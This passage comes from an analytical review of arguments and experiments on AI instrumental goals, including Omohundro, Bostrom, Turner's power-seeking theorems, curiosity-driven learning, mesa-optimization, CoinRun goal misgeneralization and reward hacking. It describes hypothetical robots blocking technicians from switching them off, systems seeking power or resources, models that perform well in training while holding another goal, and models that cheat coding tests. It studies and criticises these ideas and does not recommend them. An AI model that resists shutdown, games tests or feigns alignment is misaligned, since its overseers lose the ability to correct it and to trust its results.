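Here sₜ is the state of the world at a later time t, V₀ is how the machine values states now, and E is the average over possible outcomes. A machine with these preferences scores every later moment by its current values, so it counts a change of values as a loss. This is a good reply about such machines, but it means that goal protection depends on how people build the machine and that rationality alone does not guarantee it.

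The wording of the goal matters too. The chess robot presumably keeps a count of its wins. If its goal is to maximize that count, it can change the number and stop playing, but changing the number achieves nothing if its goal is to win actual games.

Self-protection is the best-known drive. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay switched on, since it can't play chess when it is off.

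Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on, and none if a technician unplugs it. Blocking the plug costs as much effort as winning ten games and has only a 5% chance of working. Blocking is then worth

0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = 40 games

Letting the technician proceed is worth nothing, so the robot blocks the plug. If the designers had added a penalty of 100 games for obstructing a technician, blocking would be worth −60 and the robot would stand aside. That is one way to counteract a drive explicitly. But the penalty has to keep up with the stakes. If the robot could win a million more games, blocking would be worth

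0.05 × 1,000,000 − 10 − 100 = 49,890 games

and the penalty would make almost no difference.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space it searches, which consists of board positions. With more computing power, the program would look further ahead in the same game, but it would never discover that a technician could unplug it. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which is why they don't resist being closed. But Omohundro is describing a robot that plans its actions in the physical world, and the post itself anticipates a reply about algorithms with an extended search space. The objection therefore limits the drive to resist shutdown to machines whose plans cover their own situation, including the fact that they can be unplugged.

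The argument also assumes that nobody else will do the job. The traffic controller should accept a better replacement, and a chess robot that cared only about good chess being played somewhere could do the same. Omohundro expects machines to make copies of themselves as insurance, but thinks each would usually still protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

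Finally, Omohundro expects machines to acquire resources and use them efficiently. The chess robot could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. He compares it to a "paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". This follows only if what the robot steals is worth more to it than the effort and risk of stealing, and nothing else in its utility function counts against theft. Omohundro proposes building machines with cooperative goals and creating laws to restrain them. His argument doesn't require the machine to have evolved, so Drexler's point in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that our intuitions about intelligence come from biology isn't enough to dismiss it.

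### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom gave these ideas their standard form in 2012. His orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. For example, a superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. Similarly, Bostrom can allow that some moral facts would motivate any fully rational being, because a machine might be extremely intelligent without being fully rational in that sense. If Bostrom is correct,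 nobody should count on intelligence alone to lead a machine to do what is right, though Yudkowsky still thought in 2000 that it could.

Bostrom mentions some small exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis only concerns what is possible. It doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely, or that designers could easily install whichever goal they like. Bostrom adds that it would probably be easier to build a machine that cares only about the digits of pi than one with human values. That seemed more obvious when people expected to write a machine's goals by hand than it does now that developers train models on human writing.

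Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis offers a way to predict some of what a superintelligence would do, even if it could want almost anything. Some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom prefers not to call these things drives. He says that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one helps most people get on with what they care about.

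Bostrom lists five such goals, each with conditions. An agent has a reason to preserve itself if its goal extends into the future and it can do more for that goal by continuing to exist. But software that can copy itself may care little about any one copy, so Bostrom thinks that keeping its final goal is more fundamental for such an agent than survival. An agent might still change its final goals if nobody trusted it. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others check that it had, so that it could make deals.

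Becoming more intelligent is useful only if the benefit justifies the resources it takes. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable advisers might likewise not need to know some things itself. Better technology, the fourth item, also takes resources, and an agent may have no use for a particular invention.

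Bostrom makes his boldest claim about resources. He considers a machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the machine would continue as long as checking used up nothing it cared about and it had nothing better to do. In practice, it would stop if each check used up even a little of something it cared about.

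Bostrom's most dramatic conclusions concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which could use a single self-copying space probe to bring in the resources of other star systems with almost no extra effort. For agents with weaker technology, acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile. For agents with powerful rivals, Bostrom says, the strategic questions are not yet fully understood. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses formal methods to reach a similar conclusion, that the idea of power as a convergent goal contains some truth but may predict little, because we often can't say which option gives an agent more power until we know its goals. The paper finds that the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, but nobody has yet built such an agent.

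Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. One natural answer is that something promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this depends on what it is compared with. A spare battery makes a warehouse robot more likely to finish its round than no spare battery does, but it may make success less likely than better wheels would have done for the same money.

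Bostrom's theses imply that a machine's good behaviour in tests may not last, because behaviour that rests on instrumental reasons is reliable only while those reasons hold. A machine that calculates pi might cooperate with people for years because cooperation brings it more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying people, its behaviour would change at once, even though its goal had stayed the same.

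### A theorem about keeping options open

Omohundro and Bostrom argued in words, whereas Turner, Smith and colleagues proved theorems about simple model worlds in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). In these worlds, an agent moves between a finite number of states by taking actions, and a reward function R gives each state a number. A policy specifies the agent's action in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.

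They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they take many possible reward functions, work out how well the agent could do under each one from a given state s, and average the results:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, given R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward for being in s, whatever it does next. The fraction at the front rescales the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

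Suppose a robot stands at a fork. A switch on the left turns it off for good. A hall on the right leads to three rooms, where it must choose one and stay forever. Assume at first that each state's reward is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Once the robot is off, it gets the same reward R(off) at every step, and V\* is R(off) / (1 − γ). Putting this into the formula gives

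POWER(off) = average of R(off) = 1/2

From the hall, the robot can pick the best of the rooms A, B and C. The average of the highest of three such numbers is 3/4, so

POWER(hall) = average of max(A, B, C) = 3/4

Going right therefore seeks more power than going left, in the sense that Turner and colleagues define.

The best direction for the robot depends on its reward function. If the robot maximizes only its long-run average reward, passing through the hall doesn't matter, and switching off is best only if R(off) is the highest of the four values. If all four are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so switching off is best with probability 1/4.

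With more rooms, the fraction shrinks. Turner and colleagues give an example from the video game Pac-Man, in which a ghost is waiting just to the player's left. Going left ends the game at once, while the other directions leave thousands of outcomes possible. Staying alive is therefore the better choice under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

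Their theorem doesn't require random draws. Four rewards, say 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Switching off gets the 0.9 in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. So even if we start with a reward function that favours switching off, most rearrangements of it favour staying on. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they say that "most" reward functions make it optimal to seek power.

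But designers don't choose a reward function by shuffling numbers. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some arrangements may be likelier than others, and the answer changes a good deal when the four draws are not alike:

| Where the values come from | Chance that switching off is best |
|---|---|
| All four between 0 and 1 | 1 in 4 |
| Off between 0 and 1, rooms between 0 and 0.5 | 5 in 8 |
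| Off between 0 and 0.5, rooms between 0 and 1 | 1 in 32 |
| Off between 0 and 1, all three rooms sharing one value between 0 and 1 | 1 in 2 |

The 5 in 8 comes from two cases. Half the time, R(off) is above 0.5 and beats every room. The other half of the time, all four values lie between 0 and 0.5 and are again equally likely to be the highest, so switching off wins a quarter of those cases, for a total of 1/2 + 1/8. For the 1 in 32, all three rooms must fall below 0.5, which happens one time in eight, and switching off then wins one time in four.

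We can learn little from counting options until we know something about the robot's goal. A robot whose designers reward it for switching off when asked is like the 5 in 8 case, or better. A robot that has to be running to do its job is more like the 1 in 32 case. If every room serves the robot's goal equally well, as when the goal is only to stay out of the rain, the extra rooms add nothing.

The theorem also doesn't cover effects on other people. The robot in the hall, for example, takes nothing from anyone by keeping three rooms open. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents who care enough about the distant future would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but they say they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER would disempower anyone else.

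Turner later became more cautious about applying the theorem to real systems. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), he and Tadepalli point out that the real world is not fully observable and that a trained agent may not be even approximately optimal at collecting reward. They replace optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if changing some setting, such as the reward, can redirect it from one outcome to another. They show that many ways of making decisions, including some far from optimal, preserve options under most settings.

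The new result covers more systems, but it makes the word "seek" harder to justify. A robot that picked one of the four outcomes at random would also end up switched off only one time in four, without seeking anything. Like the original result, the new one depends on counting settings, but training doesn't make every setting equally likely. Turner has since said that the original paper is wrong to treat reward as what a trained agent aims at. Reward is a number that training uses to change a system, so a proof that most reward functions favour staying on doesn't show that a system trained with one of them will try to stay on.

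### Is a ruinous superintelligence a contradiction?

Richard Loosemore, a mathematician and AI researcher, thought the scenarios were incoherent. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) considers a machine that is programmed to make people happy and decides to rewire their brains so that they are happiest sitting in jars. Loosemore argues that we would question the sanity of a person who suggested this, and asks why anyone would call a machine with the same idea superintelligent. Bill Hibbard had made a similar complaint in 2006 about Yudkowsky's story of an AI that learns to value smiles and fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He objected that the AI is supposed to be clever enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

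This version of the objection conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, because the AI may be able to tell the difference and still not care about it.

Loosemore's more careful argument is about error. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong, since its concepts are vague, its information goes out of date, and it has to cut its calculations short. When its programmers protest that the jars are a terrible mistake, it should take this as evidence that its reasoning has failed. It could ignore them only if it believed its conclusions were beyond question, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks no intelligent system could tolerate such a contradiction, and that a machine built this way would probably notice the flaw and make itself safe.

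This is convincing if the machine's goal is to do what its programmers meant, as in the remedy proposed for the car-painting AI. But if its goal is to maximise happiness as its code measures it, the machine can agree that the programmers meant something else and wrote the code wrongly, without being wrong about how to achieve its own goal. Similarly, people who learn why evolution gave them a sex drive don't usually conclude that they should stop using contraception.

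Loosemore also considers a machine with extra code that compares its plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called checks like this an extremely good idea, but he warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore replies that a machine which has to ask before acting should ask before it rewires anyone. He is right if every plan must pass the check before the machine carries it out, but Yudkowsky's warning applies if approval is one more quantity to maximise, because the machine can then raise it by tampering with the people who supply it. Loosemore usefully shows that a coherent designer could choose the first kind of check, but he doesn't show that choosing the second would make the machine incoherent.

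Loosemore thinks that his opponents were misled by an old-fashioned picture of AI, in which a machine reasons with explicit statements and has a single utility function. Nobody had built such a machine with anything like human abilities. He proposes instead a system of many small elements that adjust to one another, with its goals spread across the whole, and he cites the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples. He was right to doubt that general AI would come from explicit logic, since language models are large networks and nobody writes a utility function into them. But the human examples are not very reassuring, because some people have pursued power with great determination and little regard for anyone else.

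### Having power and pursuing it

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow accepts much more of Bostrom's picture and asks how much follows from it. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He treats them as a random pick from all possible desires and asks what she would choose if she were perfectly rational. If she has n options, he counts an option as convergent when her chance of choosing it is greater than 1/n. This is a low bar, because she may still be more likely to choose something else.

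For any two acts that Sia expects to have different consequences, infinitely many desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. If all she wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, she has no reason to gather resources or improve her mind first, since that would delay the milk. Gallow finds that random desires still tend, on balance, to favour choices that leave less to chance, that preserve her desires, and that give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, and he concludes that the three tendencies he does find only weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

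The lean towards having more choices later fits the robot at the fork. But Gallow stresses that having more choices is not the same as surviving or having power, though they can coincide in a particular decision. The leanings can also conflict. Discussing a draft of the paper online, Gallow said that more plans begin by opening up options, which counts in favour of such plans, but that they also leave more to chance. He had no idea which effect would be stronger.

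Gallow's most useful point, which doesn't depend on the model, is that Bostrom moves from the claim that something would be useful to *have* to the claim that agents will probably *pursue* it. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail. Some people suggested to him that acquiring wealth would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. He answers that a drawback is something you don't want, so they are assuming something about Sia's desires.

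That answer is only half right. Time spent matters only to an agent that would rather do something else with it, but the probability of failure depends on ability as well as desire. A more capable agent is likely to fail less often, so it has one fewer reason not to try. This doesn't restore Bostrom's inference, but it does suggest that machines become more likely to pursue the goals they have as they become more capable.

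The assumption that desires are random is a bigger limitation, as Gallow recognises. He grants it to Bostrom for the sake of argument, but says it is fair to think that a system trained for a task would be more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random. If so, his results and the theorem of Turner and colleagues reveal little about any particular machine, and someone would have to find out what it was trying to do.

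*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that it matters how far an agent would go in pursuing such goals. Most people want money, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that machines would pursue power that far. Omohundro's chess robot robs banks because it values nothing except chess. A machine that also valued honesty and other people's welfare might want money but not rob banks to get it.

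The paper supports this with a small test. Its author told GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that such models understand what is wrong with the plan, which Yudkowsky had already expected of an advanced AI. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do with the power to act. It is also not enough for a machine to give people's welfare *some* weight. The chess robot had a penalty for obstructing technicians, but a million games still outweighed it. The paper calls this problem "rapid swamping" and fairly asks for reasons to expect it in the systems that people will actually build.

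### Instrumental goals as features

If instrumental goals follow from ordinary ones, engineers may be wrong to treat them as malfunctions. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, develops this idea from Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows because of what it is, but a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. Fourie regards AI systems as artefacts, whose ends come from the people who design, train and deploy them.

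When people impose an end on a thing, certain conditions become necessary for achieving it. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity. A bed needs a firm frame to support a sleeper, and a robot that is to run a warehouse for ten years has to stay in working order that long. Fourie says this explains why systems with long-term ends show robust instrumental tendencies, and he recommends managing these tendencies instead of hoping to eliminate them.

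He adds that some behaviour only resembles the pursuit of an instrumental goal. Training, users' requests and the surrounding infrastructure can interact by chance to produce it, although the imposed end doesn't require it. The robot parked across three chargers might be there because of a quirk in the scheduling software. An engineer could end that behaviour by fixing the quirk, but a robot that hoards chargers because this moves more parcels would have a reason to find another way to hoard them.

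Fourie's account fits the goals that a machine derives from its orders, but his conclusion goes further than his argument supports. A hypothetical necessity holds only for a given end, so people can sometimes remove it by changing that end. If the robot's job is to run the warehouse until the manager tells it to stop, staying on after that does nothing for the job.

Even when a machine's final goal stays the same, achieving it may require less than it seems. A robot that has to work for ten years needs maintenance, and probably needs to let technicians switch it off for this from time to time. It would need to resist them only if they meant to stop the work for good and its goal gave it a reason to prevent that. Fourie himself says the empirical evidence about instrumental goals is limited.

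## Goals that come from training and from built-in curiosity, 2017 to 2026

Omohundro and Bostrom started with a machine that already had a final goal and asked what else it would pursue. Since 2017, researchers have run experiments that bear on a separate question, which is where the final goal comes from. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error without anyone writing a goal into it. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the system to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

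A system trained this way can end up pursuing a goal that nobody specified. Its designers may intend this, rewarding it for learning anything new and letting it choose its own activities. It can also happen against their wishes, when they reward one thing and the system learns to pursue another.

### Reward for being surprised

Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward only when it reaches one shelf out of ten thousand. If it wanders at random, it may never reach that shelf, and then it has no reward to learn from. In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a second source of reward for such systems. One part of the system predicts its next sensor readings, and the system earns a reward when the prediction is wrong. Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, described the idea in terms of curiosity and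 boredom. Researchers now call it a form of intrinsic motivation, meaning a built-in reward for learning or novelty that doesn't depend on an assigned task.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, made the idea work on video images. Their curiosity reward is

reward = (η / 2) × ‖φ̂ − φ‖²

Here φ is a list of numbers that summarises what the agent sees after it acts, φ̂ is the list it predicted, and η is a constant that sets the scale. The bars and the square mean subtracting one list from the other item by item, squaring the differences and adding them up.

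Say a robot opens a door for the first time. It predicted 0.2 and 0.5, and the actual values are 0.8 and 0.1. With η set to 1, it earns

½ × (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.26

After opening the door a few times, it might predict 0.7 and 0.1 and earn only ½ × 0.1² = 0.005, so it now does better by trying a different door.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms from the video game *Doom*, where the game gave a reward only for finding a vest. When agents started 270 steps from the vest, those without curiosity never learned to find it, while the curious ones reached a perfect score. From 350 steps, curious agents still reached a perfect score in 66% of the training runs. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent that got no reward from the game crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies on the way. It got stuck at a pit that takes 15 to 20 precise key presses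 in sequence to cross.

The scheme fails if the robot finds a television that turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so each look earns a reward of ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. That is 25 times the reward for the familiar door, and the reward never falls. The robot may therefore keep watching the television indefinitely.

Schmidhuber saw this problem as early as 1991, when *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* described a system that looks for situations in which it expects to learn something. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) explained that the system should be rewarded for improving its predictions, not for the size of its errors. The door would then give a reward while the error falls from 0.26 to 0.005, but the television would give none because the error stays at 0.125.

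Pathak and colleagues thought nobody knew a practical way to measure learning progress, so they changed what the agent has to predict. They trained the network that produces φ to guess the agent's last action from what the agent saw before and after it. Leaves blowing in the wind don't help with this, so training doesn't push the network to represent them. The agent still reached a perfect score when the researchers replaced 40% of its view with white noise.

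This remedy fails if the agent can change the channel. The network then represents the picture, because it depends on what the agent does, but the agent still can't predict it. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents learned to reach the goal with enough time. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem from 1991 onwards, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls it open. The 2025 paper returns to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding learning progress and proposes a new way to do it.

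### Staying alive because dying is dull

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received no points and no signal that a game had ended. Even so, agents that used the features Pathak and colleagues had used scored better than random play in 75% of the Atari games. When curious agents controlled both sides in *Pong*, their rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

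The agents also learned to avoid dying. Nobody had rewarded survival, but death sent an agent back to the start of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well. This looks like a small example of Omohundro's drive for self-protection. It also shows how much that drive depends on circumstances, because an agent whose death led somewhere new would have had a reason to die. The agents needn't have reasoned about this, since training made them more likely to choose moves that kept the game going.

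We should be careful about generalising from games. Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents do well in games because designers arrange levels to lead players from one new thing to the next. Curious agents did worse than random ones in some games, where points had little to do with exploring or the agent explored badly.

### Agents that set their own tasks

A curious agent seeks surprise in general and doesn't need to aim at any particular result, but some later agents do. The 2020 survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* uses the word "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate their own goals and learning signals.

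*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes how such an agent works. At the start of each round of training, the agent draws a goal from a set of possible goals. Its policy takes that goal as an input, so the agent can act differently in the same situation depending on what it is trying to do. A reward function specific to that goal then scores the result. A warehouse robot might try one night to get a red crate onto the top shelf and the next night to balance two crates on a third.

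Agents can get better at choosing goals with practice. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) describes agents that move from easy goals to harder ones until they have mastered every goal they can achieve. According to the abstract, goals should be stated in language, because an agent that can open a box and carry a lamp can then combine the words into a goal it has never tried. A designer who supplied the vocabulary might not foresee these combinations.

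These agents partly satisfy the first two premises of the early argument. They go some way towards meeting the Information premise, since they choose which data to collect and don't need anyone to label it, but people built the simulated worlds in which they collect it. The Own goals premise is true of them in one of the four senses from the start of the report, because they generate goals from motivations that their designers built in. They would probably also pass Presgraves's Idle-Gap Test, since they stay busy without instructions.

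This doesn't bring them much closer to escaping human control. Schmidhuber recommends building curiosity in because it helps a system with limited computing power solve the problems people set it. The designer wants curiosity as a means to that end, but the agent is rewarded for its discoveries whether or not they help with anything. Bostrom warned about this kind of mistake, in which designers turn an instrumental goal into a final one. Schmidhuber mentions in passing that his approach ignores the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat".

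The seriousness of the mistake depends on how the two rewards are weighted. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel and would earn a curiosity reward of 1.2 for the surprise of tearing it open. If its designers add the two rewards without weighting them, the robot will tear the parcel open, at least until it learns what parcels contain. When Burda and colleagues combined the rewards, they multiplied curiosity by 0.01. With that weight, tearing the parcel open would earn only 0.012, so the robot would deliver it.

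But a low weight helps only when the machine has something else to gain. On a night with no parcels to deliver, even 0.012 is better than nothing. The formula also applies to people, who are hard to predict and would often be the most rewarding things in the building to experiment on. Like Yudkowsky's traffic controller, a curious machine could do harm without hostility because its designers had left something out.

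### Networks that learn to search

Designers choose to build in curiosity, but in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask whether training could produce a goal that nobody chose, along with the means of pursuing it.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A training algorithm is an optimizer, since it searches through possible settings of a network. The network it finds may only apply learned rules of thumb, or it may search as well. They call a network that searches a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word they use to mean the opposite of "meta".

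A mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the one used in training. For example, an agent might be trained to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent might competently search for a way to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues also compare training to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced people who use contraception. They say in a footnote that they don't expect this analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

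In their worst case, a system has learned what its trainers reward but has a different goal, and it performs well in training as a means to that goal, much as Bostrom's pi-calculating machine cooperated with people.

Why would training produce a searcher when habits might do? Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model. Training has a fixed budget P of "optimization power", which we can think of as effort spent on narrowing down the possibilities. The system faces N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Giving the network the ability to do an amount x of searching for itself costs f(x), and training spreads the rest of the budget over the N situations. Each situation then receives

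(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training should favour the x that makes this largest. For example, suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². With only two kinds of situation, the best x is 1, and nearly all the effort goes into ready-made habits. With 20 kinds, the best x is 10, which uses up the whole budget. The best x rises because habits have to cover each situation separately, while an ability to search works in all of them.

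They expect other conditions to matter too. A short general procedure for solving mazes takes less space than a long list of turns, so pressure towards simple networks favours search. Memory also favours search because it lets a network store intermediate results. Predicting people may require a model of how people pursue goals, and a network could reuse that model to pursue goals itself. Narrow tasks and penalties on computing time make search less likely. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it may never produce a network that searches if a partial search procedure doesn't improve performance.

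Large language models meet several of the conditions that favour learned search. They learn from human writing, handle a very wide range of tasks, and often write out intermediate steps that they can refer back to. Learned search is therefore more plausible in them than in the systems of 2019, but this doesn't show that it occurs. The formula also assumes that training finds the best division of effort, and the point about small improvements gives us reason to doubt that assumption.

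The weakness of the whole theory is that it depends on what happens inside a network. Hubinger and colleagues admit that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one. This may not matter much for the argument about control, because a robot that competently pursues the wrong thing is a problem for its owner whether it chooses its actions by search or by habit.

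### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem, but say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any.

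In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 different levels for 200 million steps, until the agents reliably reached the coin. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward was always for getting the coin, as intended. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so training could have produced either goal, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

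A follow-up test shows how hard it can be to identify a learned goal. The researchers made the wall permeable to check whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply to the right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. A second part of the network, the critic, estimated how much reward was coming. Its estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference to them. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, although they were trained together on the same reward.

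Another of their experiments is closer to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Bostrom about instrumental goals that become final ones. An agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so looking for more keys was always worthwhile. The researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Yudkowsky argued that a machine would not turn a useful means into an end, but his argument doesn't apply to this agent, because the training algorithm, not the agent, shaped its habits.

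Froese and colleagues thought that talk of machines having goals was usually metaphorical. Langosco and colleagues give it a definite meaning by comparing two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent is pursuing some reward, or that it is following fixed reactions to what it sees. In a small grid world, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the target's former location was goal-directed, compared with 0.0674 for a path typical of an agent that had only memorised a route. But the researchers constructed these paths by rule instead of taking them from trained agents, and they say that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds. For CoinRun, the evidence for a goal is what the agent did when the level changed.

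Agents became much better at pursuing the coin when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reported success with an agent that trained only on the original levels and then kept learning on the altered ones without reward information.

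All of these fixes require somebody to suspect that the coin's position matters, or at least to give the agent some levels where it varies. That is easy in a game with one coin but much harder for a system that works in offices and hospitals, because thousands of things occur together in its training and nobody has listed them.

Goal misgeneralisation can therefore give a machine a goal that nobody assigned, and this has happened in real but very simple systems. The CoinRun agent has no information that it is in a game or that anyone could switch it off. Like the robot that tidied shelves unasked, it satisfies the "Own goals" condition but poses no threat.

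### Learning to cheat

In reward hacking, a system gets a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. This differs from CoinRun, where the reward was correct but the agent scored poorly on it. For example, a model rewarded for writing code that passes a set of tests may learn to write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, without solving the problem.

The cheating is a nuisance in itself, but it would matter more for the argument about control if a model that learned to cheat on code also behaved badly elsewhere. There was some reason to expect this, because researchers had found that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in ways unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment.

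*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, tested whether reward hacking has the same effect. The researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking in coding tasks and compared it with a version trained without them. Both versions scored 0% on the main test of misaligned behaviour. Suspecting subtler effects, the researchers also measured deception on three sets of questions and concluded that reward hacking does cause some misaligned behaviour. A feature they associate with a "toxic persona" was more active in the version trained on reward hacking, even on the main test.

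This is weak support for the worry. Learning to cheat seems to have changed more than the model's coding, but not enough for the main test to detect. The internal feature is a reason to investigate further, though a change inside a network isn't itself bad behaviour. The model also learned from collected examples, and one that discovered its own cheats during long reinforcement learning might generalise differently.

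The experiment also doesn't show whether the model acquired a goal of passing tests, a goal of getting reward, or only a habit of taking certain shortcuts in code. All three would produce the same behavior on the coding tasks, just as seeking the coin and moving right did in CoinRun's training levels.

### Which motivations does training favour?

A training algorithm can score only what a system does, so a motivation should gain influence in training to the extent that it leads to behaviour that scores well. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has developed this idea into the "behavioural selection model". Selection pressure, which Moravec expected to act on companies in space, here acts on the motivations within a single system.

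A coding model could be motivated to do what its users intend, to make the tests pass, or to gain influence after training by scoring well now. If every test is sound, all three motivations lead to the same code, so training can't distinguish between them. If some tests reward cheating, the first motivation leads to lower scores than the other two, because a model that has it won't cheat to get the reward.

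Even a small difference can add up. Suppose cheating pays on 5% of tasks, so that helpfulness scores 95 where passing the tests scores 100, and suppose that each round of training multiplies a motivation's influence in proportion to its score. After 100 rounds, passing the tests has gained on helpfulness by a factor of

(100 / 95)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 169

Real training doesn't follow such a simple rule, but the example shows why developers worry about a few bad tests among many good ones. It also shows that they can remove the advantage by repairing the tests.

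The main weakness of this reasoning is that the outcome depends on where the system starts, which we can't work out from selection alone. In the example, if helpfulness started with 1,000 times as much influence as passing the tests, it would still be ahead by about six to one after the 100 rounds. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing before anyone rewards them for code, so some motivations probably come more easily to them than others. We can't assume that all motivations start equal, just as we can't assume that designers choose reward functions at random.

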